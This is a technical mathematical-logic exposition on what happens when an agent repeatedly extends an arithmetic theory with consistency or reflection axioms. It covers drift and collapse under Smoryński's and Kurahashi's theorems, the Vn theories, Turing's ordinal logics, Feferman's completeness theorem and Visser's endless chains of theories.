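Suppose T is consistent and proves a false Σ1 sentence θ, "some number passes a certain mechanical check". Call a number that passes the check a witness of θ. Since θ is false, it has no witnesses. The usual method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence σ that PA proves equivalent to this:

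Some number x is a witness of θ, and no number below x codes a T-proof of σ.

Kurahashi would write the right-hand side as θ ≼ Prov(σ), where ≼ means that the first sentence has a witness no larger than any witness of the second. So σ is the claim that a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on finds a witness of θ without first finding a T-proof of σ. This Σ1 sentence is false because θ has no witness.

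T does not prove σ, for the same reason as in the argument about Uk. If some number m coded a T-proof of σ, finite calculations in T would show that this proof comes before any witness of θ. T would then also prove not-σ, so it would be inconsistent.

T + Con(T) does prove σ. To see this, we repeat the previous argument inside T.

1. Assume not-σ. T proves θ, so θ has a least witness x.
2. Since σ fails, some number y below x codes a T-proof of σ. No number up to y is a witness of θ.
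3. "Some number y codes a T-proof of σ, and no number up to y is a witness of θ" is a Σ1 sentence. By formalised Σ1-completeness, T proves it.
4. That sentence implies not-σ, so T proves not-σ. By step 2, T also proves σ, so T is inconsistent.

All four steps take place in T, so T proves "if not-σ, then T is inconsistent". Therefore T + Con(T) proves σ. Step 3 needs formalised Σ1-completeness because we can't replace y with a particular number and carry out a calculation, since y may be larger than every standard natural number in a non-standard model of T.

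So T + Con(T) proves a false Σ1 sentence that T does not prove. If T + Con(T) is consistent, as W + Con(W) is, the round is a case of drift.

In Smoryński's version of σ, the first search also succeeds if it finds a T-proof of the sentence's negation. This ensures that T does not refute the sentence, even when T proves its own inconsistency. W does not prove its own inconsistency, so it does not refute the simpler σ either.

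### What the new false sentence means

For W, if θ is ¬Con(ZFC), then σ becomes "some number codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, and no smaller number codes a W-proof of this sentence".

Consider a program q that examines the numbers in order. If it finds a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, it halts. If it finds a W-proof of σ first, it enters an endless loop. PA proves that q halts if and only if σ is true. In fact neither proof exists, so q searches forever. W proves that a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1 exists, but does not decide whether a W-proof of σ comes earlier. Adding Con(W), which is true, leads the agent to conclude that the ZFC-proof comes first and so to a new false belief, that q halts.

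W proves "W is inconsistent or q halts" but proves neither half. Smoryński's 1981 paper shows that this is typical of theories that are not Σ1-sound. T is Σ1-sound if and only if, whenever it proves a disjunction of two Σ1 sentences, it proves at least one of them. Smoryński credits this theorem to Harvey Friedman, to Don Jensen and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, and to David Guaspari.

Before any endorsement, W also proves the false statement that W proves σ. The argument, carried out in W, has two cases. If σ is true, W proves it by formalised Σ1-completeness. If σ is false, then because θ has a witness, a W-proof of σ must come before that witness. Adding the local reflection axiom "if W proves σ, then σ" therefore makes the false sentence σ a theorem, and Smoryński's theorem shows that adding Con(W) is enough to do the same.

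The self-referential sentence also yields a more general result, called the FGH theorem after Friedman, Warren Goldfarb and Leo Harrington. For every Σ1 sentence θ there is a sentence φ such that PA + Con(T) proves "θ if and only if T proves φ". Given Con(W), this makes "ZFC is inconsistent" equivalent to "W proves σ". *On a Question of Hamkins'* (2025) reports that John Shepherdson found the argument before any of the three. Saitou and Noguchi have since verified the theorem by computer, for theories that may have less induction than PA.

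The argument above works for any reasonable coding of proofs as numbers, even though σ compares the positions of two proofs and a different coding could change which comes first. The argument needs only that a machine can check each number and that PA can formalise the checks. *Turing jumps through provability* (2015) similarly remarks that changing the coding cannot destroy the useful information in the comparison of two proofs made by the sentence in Rosser's theorem.

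### Drift in every round

Kogure and Kurahashi extend Smoryński's theorem from the first round to every finite round. Let Conⁿ(T) be the iterated consistency statement defined earlier, so that T + Conⁿ(T) is equivalent to the agent's theory after n rounds. They show that for each n, T is Σ1-sound if and only if T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent and adding the next consistency statement to that theory yields no new Σ1 theorems.

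If T is not Σ1-sound, every round that starts from a consistent theory adds false Σ1 theorems. To see why, suppose that T proves the false sentence θ. The agent never removes axioms, so its theory still proves θ after n rounds. That theory is therefore not Σ1-sound, and Smoryński's theorem applies to it as it did to T. So if even one round starts from a consistent theory and adds no Σ1 theorems, T must be Σ1-sound, and then no other round adds any.

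W starts every finite round with a consistent theory, so it drifts in all of them. The same argument covers the later rounds of uniform reflection, because the theory at each position proves ¬Con(ZFC) and uniform reflection for that theory includes its consistency statement. The agent's set of false claims about halting programs keeps growing but never includes every such claim, because the theory in each round is consistent and the next round always adds more.

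The corollary also covers stronger steps. If T is Σ1-sound, the agent can move from T + Conⁿ(T) to any theory between it and T + Rfn(T) without adding a Σ1 theorem. If T is not Σ1-sound, adding Rfn(T) to T causes drift in a single round, because Rfn(T) includes Con(T). All of this drift comes from the reflection axioms for Σ1 sentences. Lev Beklemishev proved, and Kogure and Kurahashi prove in a more general form, that once the agent has added "if T proves φ, then φ" for every Σ1 sentence φ, the remaining local reflection axioms give no further Σ1 theorems. This holds whether or not T is Σ1-sound, so the absence of drift in this last step is not evidence that T is Σ1-sound.

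Let Tω be T together with Conⁿ(T) for every n, which combines all the finite rounds of consistency endorsement. T + Rfn(T) contains Tω. Kogure and Kurahashi leave open whether T must be Σ1-sound if Tω is consistent and T + Rfn(T) proves no Σ1 sentences beyond those of Tω. In other words, they ask whether one round of local reflection on an unsound theory like W always adds false Σ1 sentences that no finite number of consistency rounds would produce.

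Smoryński's theorem would answer the question if T + Rfn(T) proved Con(Tω), but it doesn't. S. V. Goryachev showed that T + Rfn(T) and Tω prove the same Π1 sentences. PA can formalise his result, so it proves that one theory is consistent if and only if the other is. If T + Rfn(T) proved Con(Tω), it would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

### True and false endorsements

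Con(W) is true, and local reflection adds no new false axiom to W or any other theory. Uniform reflection does add one to W, even if the agent applies it only to Σ1 formulas. That restricted form amounts to the single sentence 1Con(W), "every Σ1 sentence that W proves is true". 1Con(W) is false because W proves the false Σ1 sentence ¬Con(ZFC). It is new because it implies Con(W), which W does not prove.

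The difference arises because 1Con(W) combines many cases in one sentence. The local axiom for ¬Con(ZFC) is false but already a theorem of W, while the local axioms that W does not prove are all true. 1Con(W) is false because it covers the false case, and W cannot prove it because it also covers the cases that W does not prove.

For W, the false axiom 1Con(W) causes no more drift than a true axiom of the same strength. W proves that it has the same theorems as PA, so over W the false sentence 1Con(W) is equivalent to the true sentence 1Con(PA). If the agent added 1Con(PA) instead, it would have the same theory and the same false theorems, all of which come from ¬Con(ZFC).

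The false axiom matters if the agent later withdraws ¬Con(ZFC). PA proves that W proves ¬Con(ZFC), because ¬Con(ZFC) is an axiom of W. An agent that drops ¬Con(ZFC) but keeps 1Con(W), or all of Rfn(W), can therefore combine it with PA to prove ¬Con(ZFC) again. The local reflection axiom for ¬Con(ZFC) was redundant while the agent accepted W, but not after it withdraws ¬Con(ZFC). Con(W) has no such effect, because PA + Con(W) is sound.

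| Endorsement of W | New axioms | Drift over W | Result if the agent then drops ¬Con(ZFC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con(W) | true | yes | sound theory |
| Rfn(W) | true, apart from those W already proves | yes | proves ¬Con(ZFC) again |
| 1Con(W) | false | yes | proves ¬Con(ZFC) again |

Statements weaker than Con(T) can also cause drift. One example is the Π1 sentence from Rosser's theorem, which amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then T has an earlier proof of its negation". PA proves that this sentence follows from Con(T). Kogure and Kurahashi cite Vítězslav Švejdar's theorem that it is Σ1-conservative over T only when T is Σ1-sound.

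Basing reflection on the "consistency-minded" proofs that Smith considers does not help either. Kurahashi has shown that the axioms "if φ has such a proof, then φ", for all Σ1 sentences φ, add false Σ1 theorems to every consistent theory that is not Σ1-sound.

Some new true axioms are harmless even for W. *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (Kurahashi and Okawa, 2019) cites Guaspari's result that every consistent theory extending PA has Π1 sentences that it does not prove and that are Σ1-conservative over it. These sentences are hard to recognise. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) notes that a Π1 sentence is Σ1-conservative over a Σ1-sound theory exactly when it is true. Over a theory that is not Σ1-sound, the set of harmless Π1 sentences is Π2-complete, so we can translate every Π2 question, such as whether a program halts on every input, into whether some Π1 axiom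 is harmless. An agent that started from W therefore could not compute which Π1 axioms are harmless, even if it could look up whether any given program halts.

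## A theory that errs only on more complex statements

W and all the theories Uk prove that some search succeeds when it does not. Other theories prove nothing false about whether a search succeeds or a program halts, but do prove false Σ2 sentences, which are at the next level of complexity. An example is V1 = PA + ¬1Con(PA). Its extra axiom is the claim that PA proves some false Σ1 sentence, or equivalently, that some program runs forever although PA proves that it halts.

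This claim can be restated using a single program r, which takes a number as input and checks whether it codes a PA-proof that some program halts. If so, r runs that program and halts if the program does. On every other input, r halts at once. PA proves that 1Con(PA) is equivalent to "r halts on every input", a Π2 sentence that is true because PA is sound. The axiom of V1 is equivalent to the false Σ2 sentence "r runs forever on some input".

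This axiom is weaker than the axiom of any Uk. If PA is Σ1-sound, then it is consistent with the true Π1 sentences, so PA(1), PA(2) and so on are all consistent. PA proves this implication for each k. A contradiction in PA(k) would therefore mean that PA is not Σ1-sound, so every Uk proves the axiom of V1.

### Right about every halting program

Suppose V1 proved "p halts" for some program p that runs forever. Let π be the true Π1 sentence "p never halts".

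1. V1 refutes π, so PA + π refutes the extra axiom of V1. In other words, PA + π proves 1Con(PA).
2. Now reason inside PA + π. If PA + π were inconsistent, PA would prove "p halts". By 1Con(PA), p would then halt, contradicting π. So PA + π proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + π is inconsistent. But all its axioms are true, so this is impossible.

V1 is therefore Σ1-sound, which means that any program it proves to halt does halt. Σ1-soundness implies Π2-soundness, so V1 is also right whenever it proves that a program halts on every input.

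V1 proves the false statement that r runs forever on some input. For each particular number m, r halts on m, and V1 proves this by tracing the run. V1 is therefore ω-inconsistent, as U0 is. In a model of V1, the input on which r runs forever is a non-standard number, which no one could write down.

### Axioms that cannot do harm

Endorsing W or Uk causes drift even when the new axiom is true. V1 is safer because it is 1-consistent, and adding true axioms that are simple enough preserves n-consistency.

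Let T be n-consistent and let π be a true Πn sentence. Then T + π is also n-consistent. Otherwise, T + π would be inconsistent with some true Πn sentence ψ, so T would be inconsistent with "π and ψ". This conjunction is true and equivalent to a Πn sentence, so T would not be n-consistent, contrary to assumption. Salehi and Seraji (2015) remark in a proof in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that true Πn sentences are closed under conjunction.

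We can repeat this step as often as we like. We can even add all the true Πn sentences at once, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them.

Con(V1) is a true Π1 sentence, so V1 + Con(V1) is still 1-consistent. The consistency statement for this new theory is again a true Π1 sentence, and the same argument applies in every later round. An agent that starts from V1 and adds its current theory's consistency statement in each round therefore never reaches a contradiction, and it doesn't drift, because its theory is Σ1-sound in every round.

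The same holds if the agent continues past the finite rounds along any well-founded ordering, including the orderings that make W inconsistent. Every statement the agent adds is a true Π1 sentence, and V1 is consistent with all true Π1 sentences taken together.

### Local reflection

Kogure and Kurahashi cite a theorem of Kreisel and Lévy that if T is Σ1-sound, then so is T + Rfn(T). This holds even though local reflection looks riskier, since its axioms cover sentences of any complexity.

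The preservation step gives a short proof that T + Rfn(T) is Σ1-sound whenever T is. T already proves the reflection axiom for each sentence it proves. For any other sentence φ, the axiom follows by logic alone from the true Π1 sentence "T does not prove φ". So T together with all the true Π1 sentences proves every axiom of Rfn(T). When T is Σ1-sound, adding those sentences leaves it Σ1-sound, and the enlarged theory contains T + Rfn(T).

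The argument applies again to T + Rfn(T), so V1 remains Σ1-sound, and therefore consistent, after every round of local reflection. The argument also works with Σn-soundness in place of Σ1-soundness, for any n ≥ 1. It fails if T is only assumed to be consistent, because a consistent theory may refute a true Π1 sentence, as U0 does.

After a round of local reflection, the agent accepts "if PA proves that p halts, then p halts" separately for each program p. It also still accepts that some program runs forever although PA proves that it halts. These beliefs are consistent because the program in the second belief can have a non-standard code, and local reflection has one axiom for each ordinary sentence but none for non-standard ones.

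### Uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas

The agent's theory cannot avoid inconsistency this way under uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas, which amounts to 1Con(V1), because uniform reflection also covers any non-standard numbers in a model. 1Con(V1) is true, since V1 is Σ1-sound. But V1 contains PA, so 1Con(V1) implies 1Con(PA), and V1 has ¬1Con(PA) as an axiom. Adding 1Con(V1) therefore makes the agent's theory inconsistent in the first round.

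The proof that V1 is Σ1-sound can be formalised in PA, so PA also proves the converse, that 1Con(PA) implies 1Con(V1). The agent has therefore added a sentence equivalent to the negation of its own false axiom, just as an agent does by adding Con(U0) to U0. PA + 1Con(V1) is sound, and the contradiction appears only when the agent adds 1Con(V1) to V1.

At the next level the endorsement itself is false, and PA can refute it. *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles* (2013) includes a lemma that PA + nCon(S) proves every Πn+1 theorem of S. The axiom of V1 is Σ2 and so also counts as Π3, which means that PA + 2Con(V1) proves it. But 2Con(V1) also implies 1Con(PA), so PA proves that V1 is not Σ2-sound. The three consistency statements about V1 thus behave differently:

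- Con(V1) is true, and V1 is consistent with it.
- 1Con(V1) is true, but V1 refutes it.
- 2Con(V1) is false, and PA refutes it.

### The family Vn

For each n, let Vn be PA + ¬nCon(PA). V0 is U0, and V1 is the theory we have been discussing. The extra axiom of Vn is a false Σn+1 sentence.

Vn is Σn-sound, and it proves exactly the same Πn+1 sentences as PA. Suppose Vn proves a Πn+1 sentence φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves nCon(PA). Since ¬φ is Σn+1, it has the form "π(x) holds for some number x", where π(x) is Πn. Working inside PA + ¬φ, take such an x. By nCon(PA), PA is consistent with the true sentence π(x), and therefore with ¬φ, which follows from π(x). (In general, as Łełyk and Walsh note, an n-consistent theory is consistent with every true Σn+1 sentence.) So PA + ¬φ proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent, which means PA proves φ. All Σn sentences count as Πn+1, so every Σn theorem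 of Vn is a theorem of PA and is true.

The soundness of Vn reflects a version of Gödel's theorem for stronger theories. *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem for Definable Theories* (2016) shows that a Σn-sound extension of PA does not prove its own Σn-soundness, even if only a Πn formula can define its set of axioms. One such theory is PA with all the true Πn sentences as axioms. No program could list these axioms, but the theory still doesn't prove nCon(PA), so it is consistent with the axiom of Vn. An agent that knew every Πn truth could still be wrong one level up. Salehi and Seraji make the same point with theories that contain every true Πn sentence and still prove a false Σn+1 sentence.

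Adding nCon(Vn) to Vn gives a contradiction, because nCon(Vn) implies nCon(PA). Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Doubly partially conservative sentences*, use these theories for n ≥ 1 to separate two notions of consistency. They show that PA proves the reflection sentences for Vn and PA equivalent, so adding the one for Vn to PA gives a sound theory, while adding it to Vn gives a contradiction.

The agent can safely add weaker endorsements of Vn. If m is less than n, then mCon(Vn) is true, because a Σn-sound theory is also Σm-sound. It is a Πm+1 sentence, and therefore also Πn, so by the preservation step, adding it leaves the theory n-consistent. The agent can then add the next such statement. For example, V5 stays 5-consistent through any number of rounds of adding 4Con, but becomes inconsistent in the first round of adding 5Con.

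### Matching the endorsement to the error

Suppose an agent repeatedly adds mCon to a theory T and eventually reaches a contradiction. By the preservation step, if T were Σm+1-sound, each new axiom would be a true Πm+1 sentence and the theory would stay consistent. So T must prove a false Σm+1 sentence. A contradiction reached by adding Con means that T proves a false Σ1 sentence. One reached by adding 1Con means that T proves a false Σ2 sentence, which may be Σ1, since every Σ1 sentence counts as Σ2.

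mCon cannot expose a theory whose errors all lie above Σm+1. An agent that limits itself to mCon is therefore safe from collapse if its base theory is Σm+1-sound, but it also learns nothing about higher errors. Σm-soundness alone is not enough, because mCon(T) is then true but one level more complex than the truths with which T must be consistent. Vm is an example of a theory for which Σm-soundness is not enough.

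Local reflection ranks with Con, even though its axioms have unbounded complexity. By Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, it can make a theory inconsistent only if the theory proves a false Σ1 sentence. Full uniform reflection includes every nCon, so it makes every Vn inconsistent in one round.

Even a reflection principle strong enough to expose the error may take many rounds to produce a contradiction. Let R(0) be PA, and let R(k+1) be R(k) + 1Con(R(k)). The theory PA + ¬1Con(R(k)) stays consistent through k rounds of 1Con and becomes inconsistent in round k + 1. The proof follows the one for Uk. After j rounds, for j up to k, the agent has R(j) + ¬1Con(R(k)), and PA proves that this theory is 1-consistent if and only if R(j) is. The starting theory is Σ1-sound, so it also stays consistent through unlimited rounds of Con. A hundred rounds of 1Con without a contradiction therefore don't show that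 the base theory is Σ2-sound.

### Errors that strong endorsements miss

Adding reflection at the right level any number of finite times can still fail to expose an error. The false axiom of W is within the range of every reflection principle from Con upwards, but W remains consistent through all the finite rounds of uniform reflection.

Some errors cause neither collapse nor drift. Let X be PA + ¬1Con(ZFC), and assume that ZFC is Σ1-sound, which is slightly stronger than assuming that it is consistent. The extra axiom is then a false Σ2 sentence. The proof that V1 is Σ1-sound also works with ZFC in place of PA, so ZFC + ¬1Con(ZFC) is Σ1-sound. This larger theory proves that every axiom of X is true of the natural numbers so, by the argument used for W, it proves everything that an agent starting from X could derive by repeated uniform reflection. The agent keeps its false axiom, but all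 the Σ1 sentences it derives are true, so it never collapses or adds a false claim that a program halts.

The next table compares these theories under repeated endorsement. "No harm" means neither collapse nor drift in any finite round.

| Theory | Lowest false theorem | Con or local reflection | 1Con | 2Con | Full uniform reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | Σ1 | collapse | collapse | collapse | collapse |
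| V1 | Σ2 | no harm | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| V2 | Σ3 | no harm | no harm | collapse | collapse |
| W | Σ1 | drift | drift | drift | drift |
| X | Σ2 | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |

Checking a theory for ω-inconsistency would not settle the matter either. Every Vn is ω-inconsistent, including those that are sound up to a very high level. Conversely, Salehi and Seraji cite a 1955 result of Kreisel's that an ω-consistent theory can prove a false Σ3 sentence. Such a theory T also remains Σ2-sound after at least one round of full uniform reflection. By a theorem of Smoryński's, which Kogure and Kurahashi cite in their 2025 paper, for n ≥ 2, T + (n−1)Con(T) is Σ2-sound exactly when no Σn formula makes T ω-inconsistent. If T is ω-consistent, this holds for every n. A proof from RFN(T) needs only finitely many of the statements nCon(T), so T + RFN(T) is Σ2-sound too. An agent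 that reflects on T in this way therefore endorses a false Σ3 theorem without collapse or drift.

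## Endorsements that run in a circle or never end

The false theorems of U0, W and V1 all come from an axiom the agent accepted before it endorsed anything. An agent that starts from PA has no false axiom, and no finite number of endorsement rounds will add one. Beyond the finite rounds the agent is less safe, because it needs a program that lists infinitely many theories to combine them into one, and its next endorsement is about whatever that program actually lists.

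### Names for the later rounds

Ordinals continue the counting numbers past all the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1 and ω+2, and much later ω², ω³ and ω^ω. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, associated a theory with every ordinal that a program can describe. Many programs describe the same ordinal, and the agent's axioms can depend on which one it uses, so each name for an ordinal has to specify a program. Stephen Kleene's system of notations uses numbers as names:

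- 1 names the ordinal 0.
- If a names an ordinal, then 2^a names the next one.
- If program e outputs names of larger and larger ordinals on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, then 3·5^e names the first ordinal above them all.

So 1, 2, 4 and 16 name 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. A number is a genuine notation if these rules make it a name.

*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) attaches a theory to every number, whether or not the number is a genuine notation. The paper uses uniform reflection, but the same scheme works for consistency statements. Let P[1] be PA, and let P[2^a] be P[a] + Con(P[a]) for a ≥ 1. Let P[3·5^e] combine PA with the theories P[b] for all the numbers b that program e outputs. For any other number n, let P[n] be PA. If a is a genuine notation, P[a] is sound, because the argument for finite rounds continues along the ordinals below the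 one that a names. Otherwise, a machine can still list the axioms of P[a], but that argument doesn't apply.

### Turing's construction

Let φ be a Π1 sentence of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check". Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code, so we can write a program e that computes the number a = 3·5^e. On input n, the program checks the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, it outputs the notation for n. If any fails, it outputs 2^a, the successor of a.

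PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose φ is false, so some number m fails the check. On input m, program e outputs 2^a.
2. P[a] therefore contains P[2^a], which is P[a] + Con(P[a]). So P[a] has its own consistency statement as an axiom.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, P[a] is inconsistent.

PA thus proves "if Con(P[a]), then φ". One stage after a, the agent has P[2^a], which includes Con(P[a]), and so it proves φ.

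If φ is true, program e just counts, a is a genuine notation for ω, and P[a] has the same axioms as the union of PA(1), PA(2) and so on. P[2^a] is then sound, and the agent has proved a true sentence that PA may be far too weak to prove. If φ is false, the endorsement runs in a circle, and P[a] is already inconsistent, even though the agent started from PA and added only consistency statements, the weakest of the five endorsements.

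If φ is Goldbach's conjecture, an agent that follows the notation "proves" it at stage ω+1 without learning anything about even numbers or primes. If the conjecture is false and its first counterexample is enormous, the agent could inspect a trillion outputs of e and find that they only count upward. To know that a is a genuine notation, the agent would have to know that the conjecture is true.

The trick works because Con(P[a]) is a statement about a description of the axioms. When φ is true, the description built from e and the ordinary description of the finite rounds give the same axioms, but PA may not prove that they do. A simpler example needs only one round. Let PA* have the axioms of PA, together with 0 = 1 if some number fails the check in φ. If φ is true, PA* has exactly the axioms of PA, yet PA + Con(PA*) proves φ. Pakhomov and colleagues note that with arbitrary computable orderings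 in place of Kleene's notations, an ordering with a single element is enough to prove any true Π1 sentence. In Kleene's system each finite ordinal has only one notation, so the trick can't be used before ω.

An agent that starts from PA and adds only consistency statements cannot end up with a consistent but unsound theory, however badly it chooses its notations. If all the statements are true, its theory is sound. If any of them is false, its theory is inconsistent, because consistency statements are Π1 and PA is inconsistent with every false Π1 sentence.

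### Why no machine recognises the genuine notations

No program can tell which numbers are genuine notations. Given any program p, Turing's construction mechanically turns the statement "p never halts" into a number a that is a genuine notation exactly when p never halts. A program that could recognise genuine notations would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No program can list the genuine notations either, because we could then decide whether p halts by running p while waiting for a to appear on the list.

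Knowing every arithmetical truth would not be enough either. Saying that an ordering is well-founded requires quantifying over all sets of numbers. Pakhomov and colleagues use the classical result that deciding whether a computable ordering is well-founded is as hard as answering any question of the form "does every set of numbers have this arithmetical property?". If a cautious agent extended its theory only along orderings it had already proved well-founded, it would have to prove φ before it could use the notation that Turing's construction builds from φ.

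In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls the results of the 1939 paper equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing. Turing had conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true arithmetical sentence, given a suitable notation for each, but Feferman refuted this in 1962.

The argument about local reflection used for V1 gives a short refutation. It showed that every axiom of Rfn(T) follows from T and the true Π1 sentences. Let Q be PA together with all those sentences. An agent that starts from PA and iterates local reflection along genuine notations therefore proves only theorems of Q. Q does not prove the true Π2 sentence 1Con(PA), so the agent never proves it either.

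### Feferman's completeness theorem

Feferman showed that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, of any complexity, iterating uniform reflection over PA along some genuine notation gives a theory that proves φ. His proof is notoriously intricate, but Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one in three steps. Their proof uses ACA₀, a theory that adds to PA the sets of numbers definable by arithmetical formulas and has the same arithmetical theorems as PA.

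1. For every arithmetical sentence φ there is a computable ordering L for which ACA₀ proves "φ is true if and only if L is well-founded". To build L, we make a tree of finite attempts to describe a counterexample to φ. When φ is false, some infinite branch describes a complete counterexample. When φ is true, every branch ends. L arranges the nodes of the tree in a line, with each node after its descendants.
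2. Transfinite induction along L says that if a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier ones, then it holds everywhere in L. PA plus this principle for all arithmetical properties has the same arithmetical theorems as ACA₀ plus "L is well-founded". It therefore proves φ.
3. Uniform reflection, repeated along L and then once more, proves transfinite induction along L. The theory at position b proves induction up to each particular position c below b. A later theory reflects on this and concludes that induction holds up to every c below b, and so up to b.

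Step 3 resembles the derivation of ordinary induction from uniform reflection over primitive recursive arithmetic, and local reflection is too weak for either argument for the same reason.

The orderings need not be very long. Pakhomov and colleagues show that an ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough for any true Π2n+1 sentence, and that length ω^n is not enough for all true Π2n sentences. With Kleene's notations, the agent can therefore prove every true arithmetical sentence using an ordering shorter than ω^ω. They treat this bound as a negative result because, if such short iterations can prove any true arithmetical sentence, the number of rounds a sentence needs is a poor measure of its strength unless we restrict the agent to natural notations.

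The theorem also doesn't give the agent a method for finding truths, since the agent would need a new notation for each sentence and a reason to trust that notation. Feferman also showed that a single path through the genuine notations can lead to every arithmetical truth. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, and that Feferman stressed how much this limits the epistemic significance of his results.

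### From PA to a false axiom without a contradiction

The argument for step 3 uses Löb's theorem instead of induction along L, so it works even if L is not well-founded. Uniform reflection along the ordering built from φ therefore proves φ even when φ is false.

Let φ be ¬Con(ZFC), the extra axiom of W. If ZFC is consistent, φ is false and its ordering L is not well-founded. The agent can check that L is a linear ordering, because PA proves it. If the agent starts from PA and repeats uniform reflection along L, mistakenly taking L to be well-founded, it ends with a theory that proves ¬Con(ZFC) and therefore contains W.

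This theory is consistent for the same reason that W stays consistent under reflection. The consistent theory ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves φ, and therefore proves that L is well-founded and that every theory along L is sound.

So the agent can acquire the false axiom of W by endorsing PA in the wrong order. Unlike the circle in Turing's construction, this mistake makes the agent's theory unsound but not inconsistent. The agent has added only uniform reflection for theories it supposed it had already reached.

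### Visser's sequence

An ordering that is not well-founded contains an endless descending sequence of positions. The theory at each of these positions endorses the theory at the next one down, and the sequence has no lowest theory from which the endorsements start.

Gödel's theorem rules out circles among consistent theories. If T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T), then T can combine the two proofs and prove its own consistency, and Łełyk and Walsh note that the same holds for a longer circle. An endless chain never returns to its starting point, so this argument does not apply. Albert Visser found a computable chain of consistent theories, each of which proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next. Łełyk and Walsh present it over a weak fragment of arithmetic. Over PA, which Visser used, the definition is:

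- A(n) = PA + RFN(A(n+1)), if no number up to n codes a ZF-proof of 0 = 1;
- A(n) = PA, otherwise.

A machine can list the axioms of A(n) without first listing those of A(n+1), so the definition works even though A(0) depends on A(1), which depends on A(2), and so on. The machine checks the numbers up to n and then writes down sentences that contain the definition of A(n+1). The method for building self-referential sentences gives a formula for "x is an axiom of A(n)" that refers to itself in this way.

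The proof that A(0) is consistent starts with an argument inside ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. Then A(n) is PA, A(n−1) is PA + RFN(PA), and A(0) comes from n rounds of uniform reflection on PA. ZF proves that PA is sound and that reflection preserves soundness, so A(0) is consistent. ZF therefore proves "if A(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

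Suppose A(0) were inconsistent. A finite calculation would show this, so ZF would prove it and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, A(0) is too.

If ZF is consistent, the search never finds a contradiction, so every A(n) contains RFN(A(n+1)) and hence proves Con(A(n+1)). A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentences, so if A(0) is consistent, then A(1) is too, and therefore A(2), and so on.

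### The false theorem in every link

Łełyk and Walsh remark that the theories in Visser's sequence are not 1-consistent. All of them prove ¬Con(ZF). Let E be PA + Con(ZF) + "some A(n) is 1-consistent". Working in E, take such an n.

1. A(n) is 1-consistent, so it is consistent with the true Π1 sentence Con(ZF).
2. Since ZF is consistent, A(n) contains RFN(A(n+1)), so it proves that A(n+1) is 1-consistent.
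3. A(n) + Con(ZF) is therefore a consistent theory that proves every axiom of E, so E is consistent.

E proves its own consistency, so E is inconsistent. Hence PA proves "if ZF is consistent, then no A(n) is 1-consistent". But A(0) proves that A(1) is 1-consistent, so A(0) proves that ZF is inconsistent, as does every later A(n). PA proves that ZF is consistent if and only if ZFC is, so every theory in the chain contains W.

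An agent working in A(0) would therefore prove that the chain stops. A(0) proves that some number n codes a contradiction in ZF, that A(n) is PA, and that A(0) comes from PA by n rounds of uniform reflection. In reality, no finite number of rounds leads from PA to A(0), because every theory reached that way is sound and A(0) is not.

Reversing the chain gives the ordinary loop. An agent that starts from A(100) and adds uniform reflection gets A(99), and after 100 rounds it has A(0). It drifts in each round, by Smoryński's theorem. If it continues past A(0), it does not collapse in any finite round, because ZF + ¬Con(ZF) proves that A(0) is sound and the argument for W applies again.

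### Endless chains of sound theories

Replacing uniform reflection with consistency removes the error. Let B(n) be PA + Con(B(n+1)) if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and PA otherwise. The same proof shows that every B(n) is consistent, so all the added consistency statements are true and every B(n) is sound. There is therefore an endless computable chain of sound theories, each proving the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay each found that such chains exist, answering a question from Haim Gaifman.

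They also showed that if C(0), C(1) and so on are consistent theories extending PA, PA cannot prove the general statement "for every n, C(n) proves Con(C(n+1))". Suppose it did, and consider the theory PA + "some C(n) is consistent". Working in this theory, take such an n. C(n) is consistent and proves that C(n+1) is consistent, so PA + "some C(n) is consistent" is itself consistent. The theory therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. PA then proves that every C(n) is inconsistent, which is false. For the sound chain B, PA can verify any particular link by a finite calculation, but to verify all of them at once the agent would need to know more, such as that ZF is consistent.

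### Where sound chains stop

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Here each link must hold but need not be provable in PA.

Let D be the statement that some program lists a chain whose first theory, C(0), is 2-consistent and in which every C(n) proves 2Con(C(n+1)). The proof works in PA + D and drops C(0) from the chain. The statement that all the remaining links hold is a true Π2 sentence, since it has the form "for every n there is a certain proof". C(0) is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence. C(0) also proves that C(1) is 2-consistent. C(0) with this sentence added therefore proves that the shortened chain satisfies D, so PA + D is consistent. This argument proves the consistency of PA + D within PA + D itself, so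 PA + D is inconsistent and D is false.

This argument assumes only that C(0) is 2-consistent, and any C(n) can serve as the first theory instead. So in every computable endless chain of 2Con endorsements, each theory proves a false Σ2 sentence. Each also proves that its successor is 2-consistent, which is false. Uniform reflection includes 2Con, so the theorem applies to Visser's sequence, whose theories even prove false Σ1 sentences.

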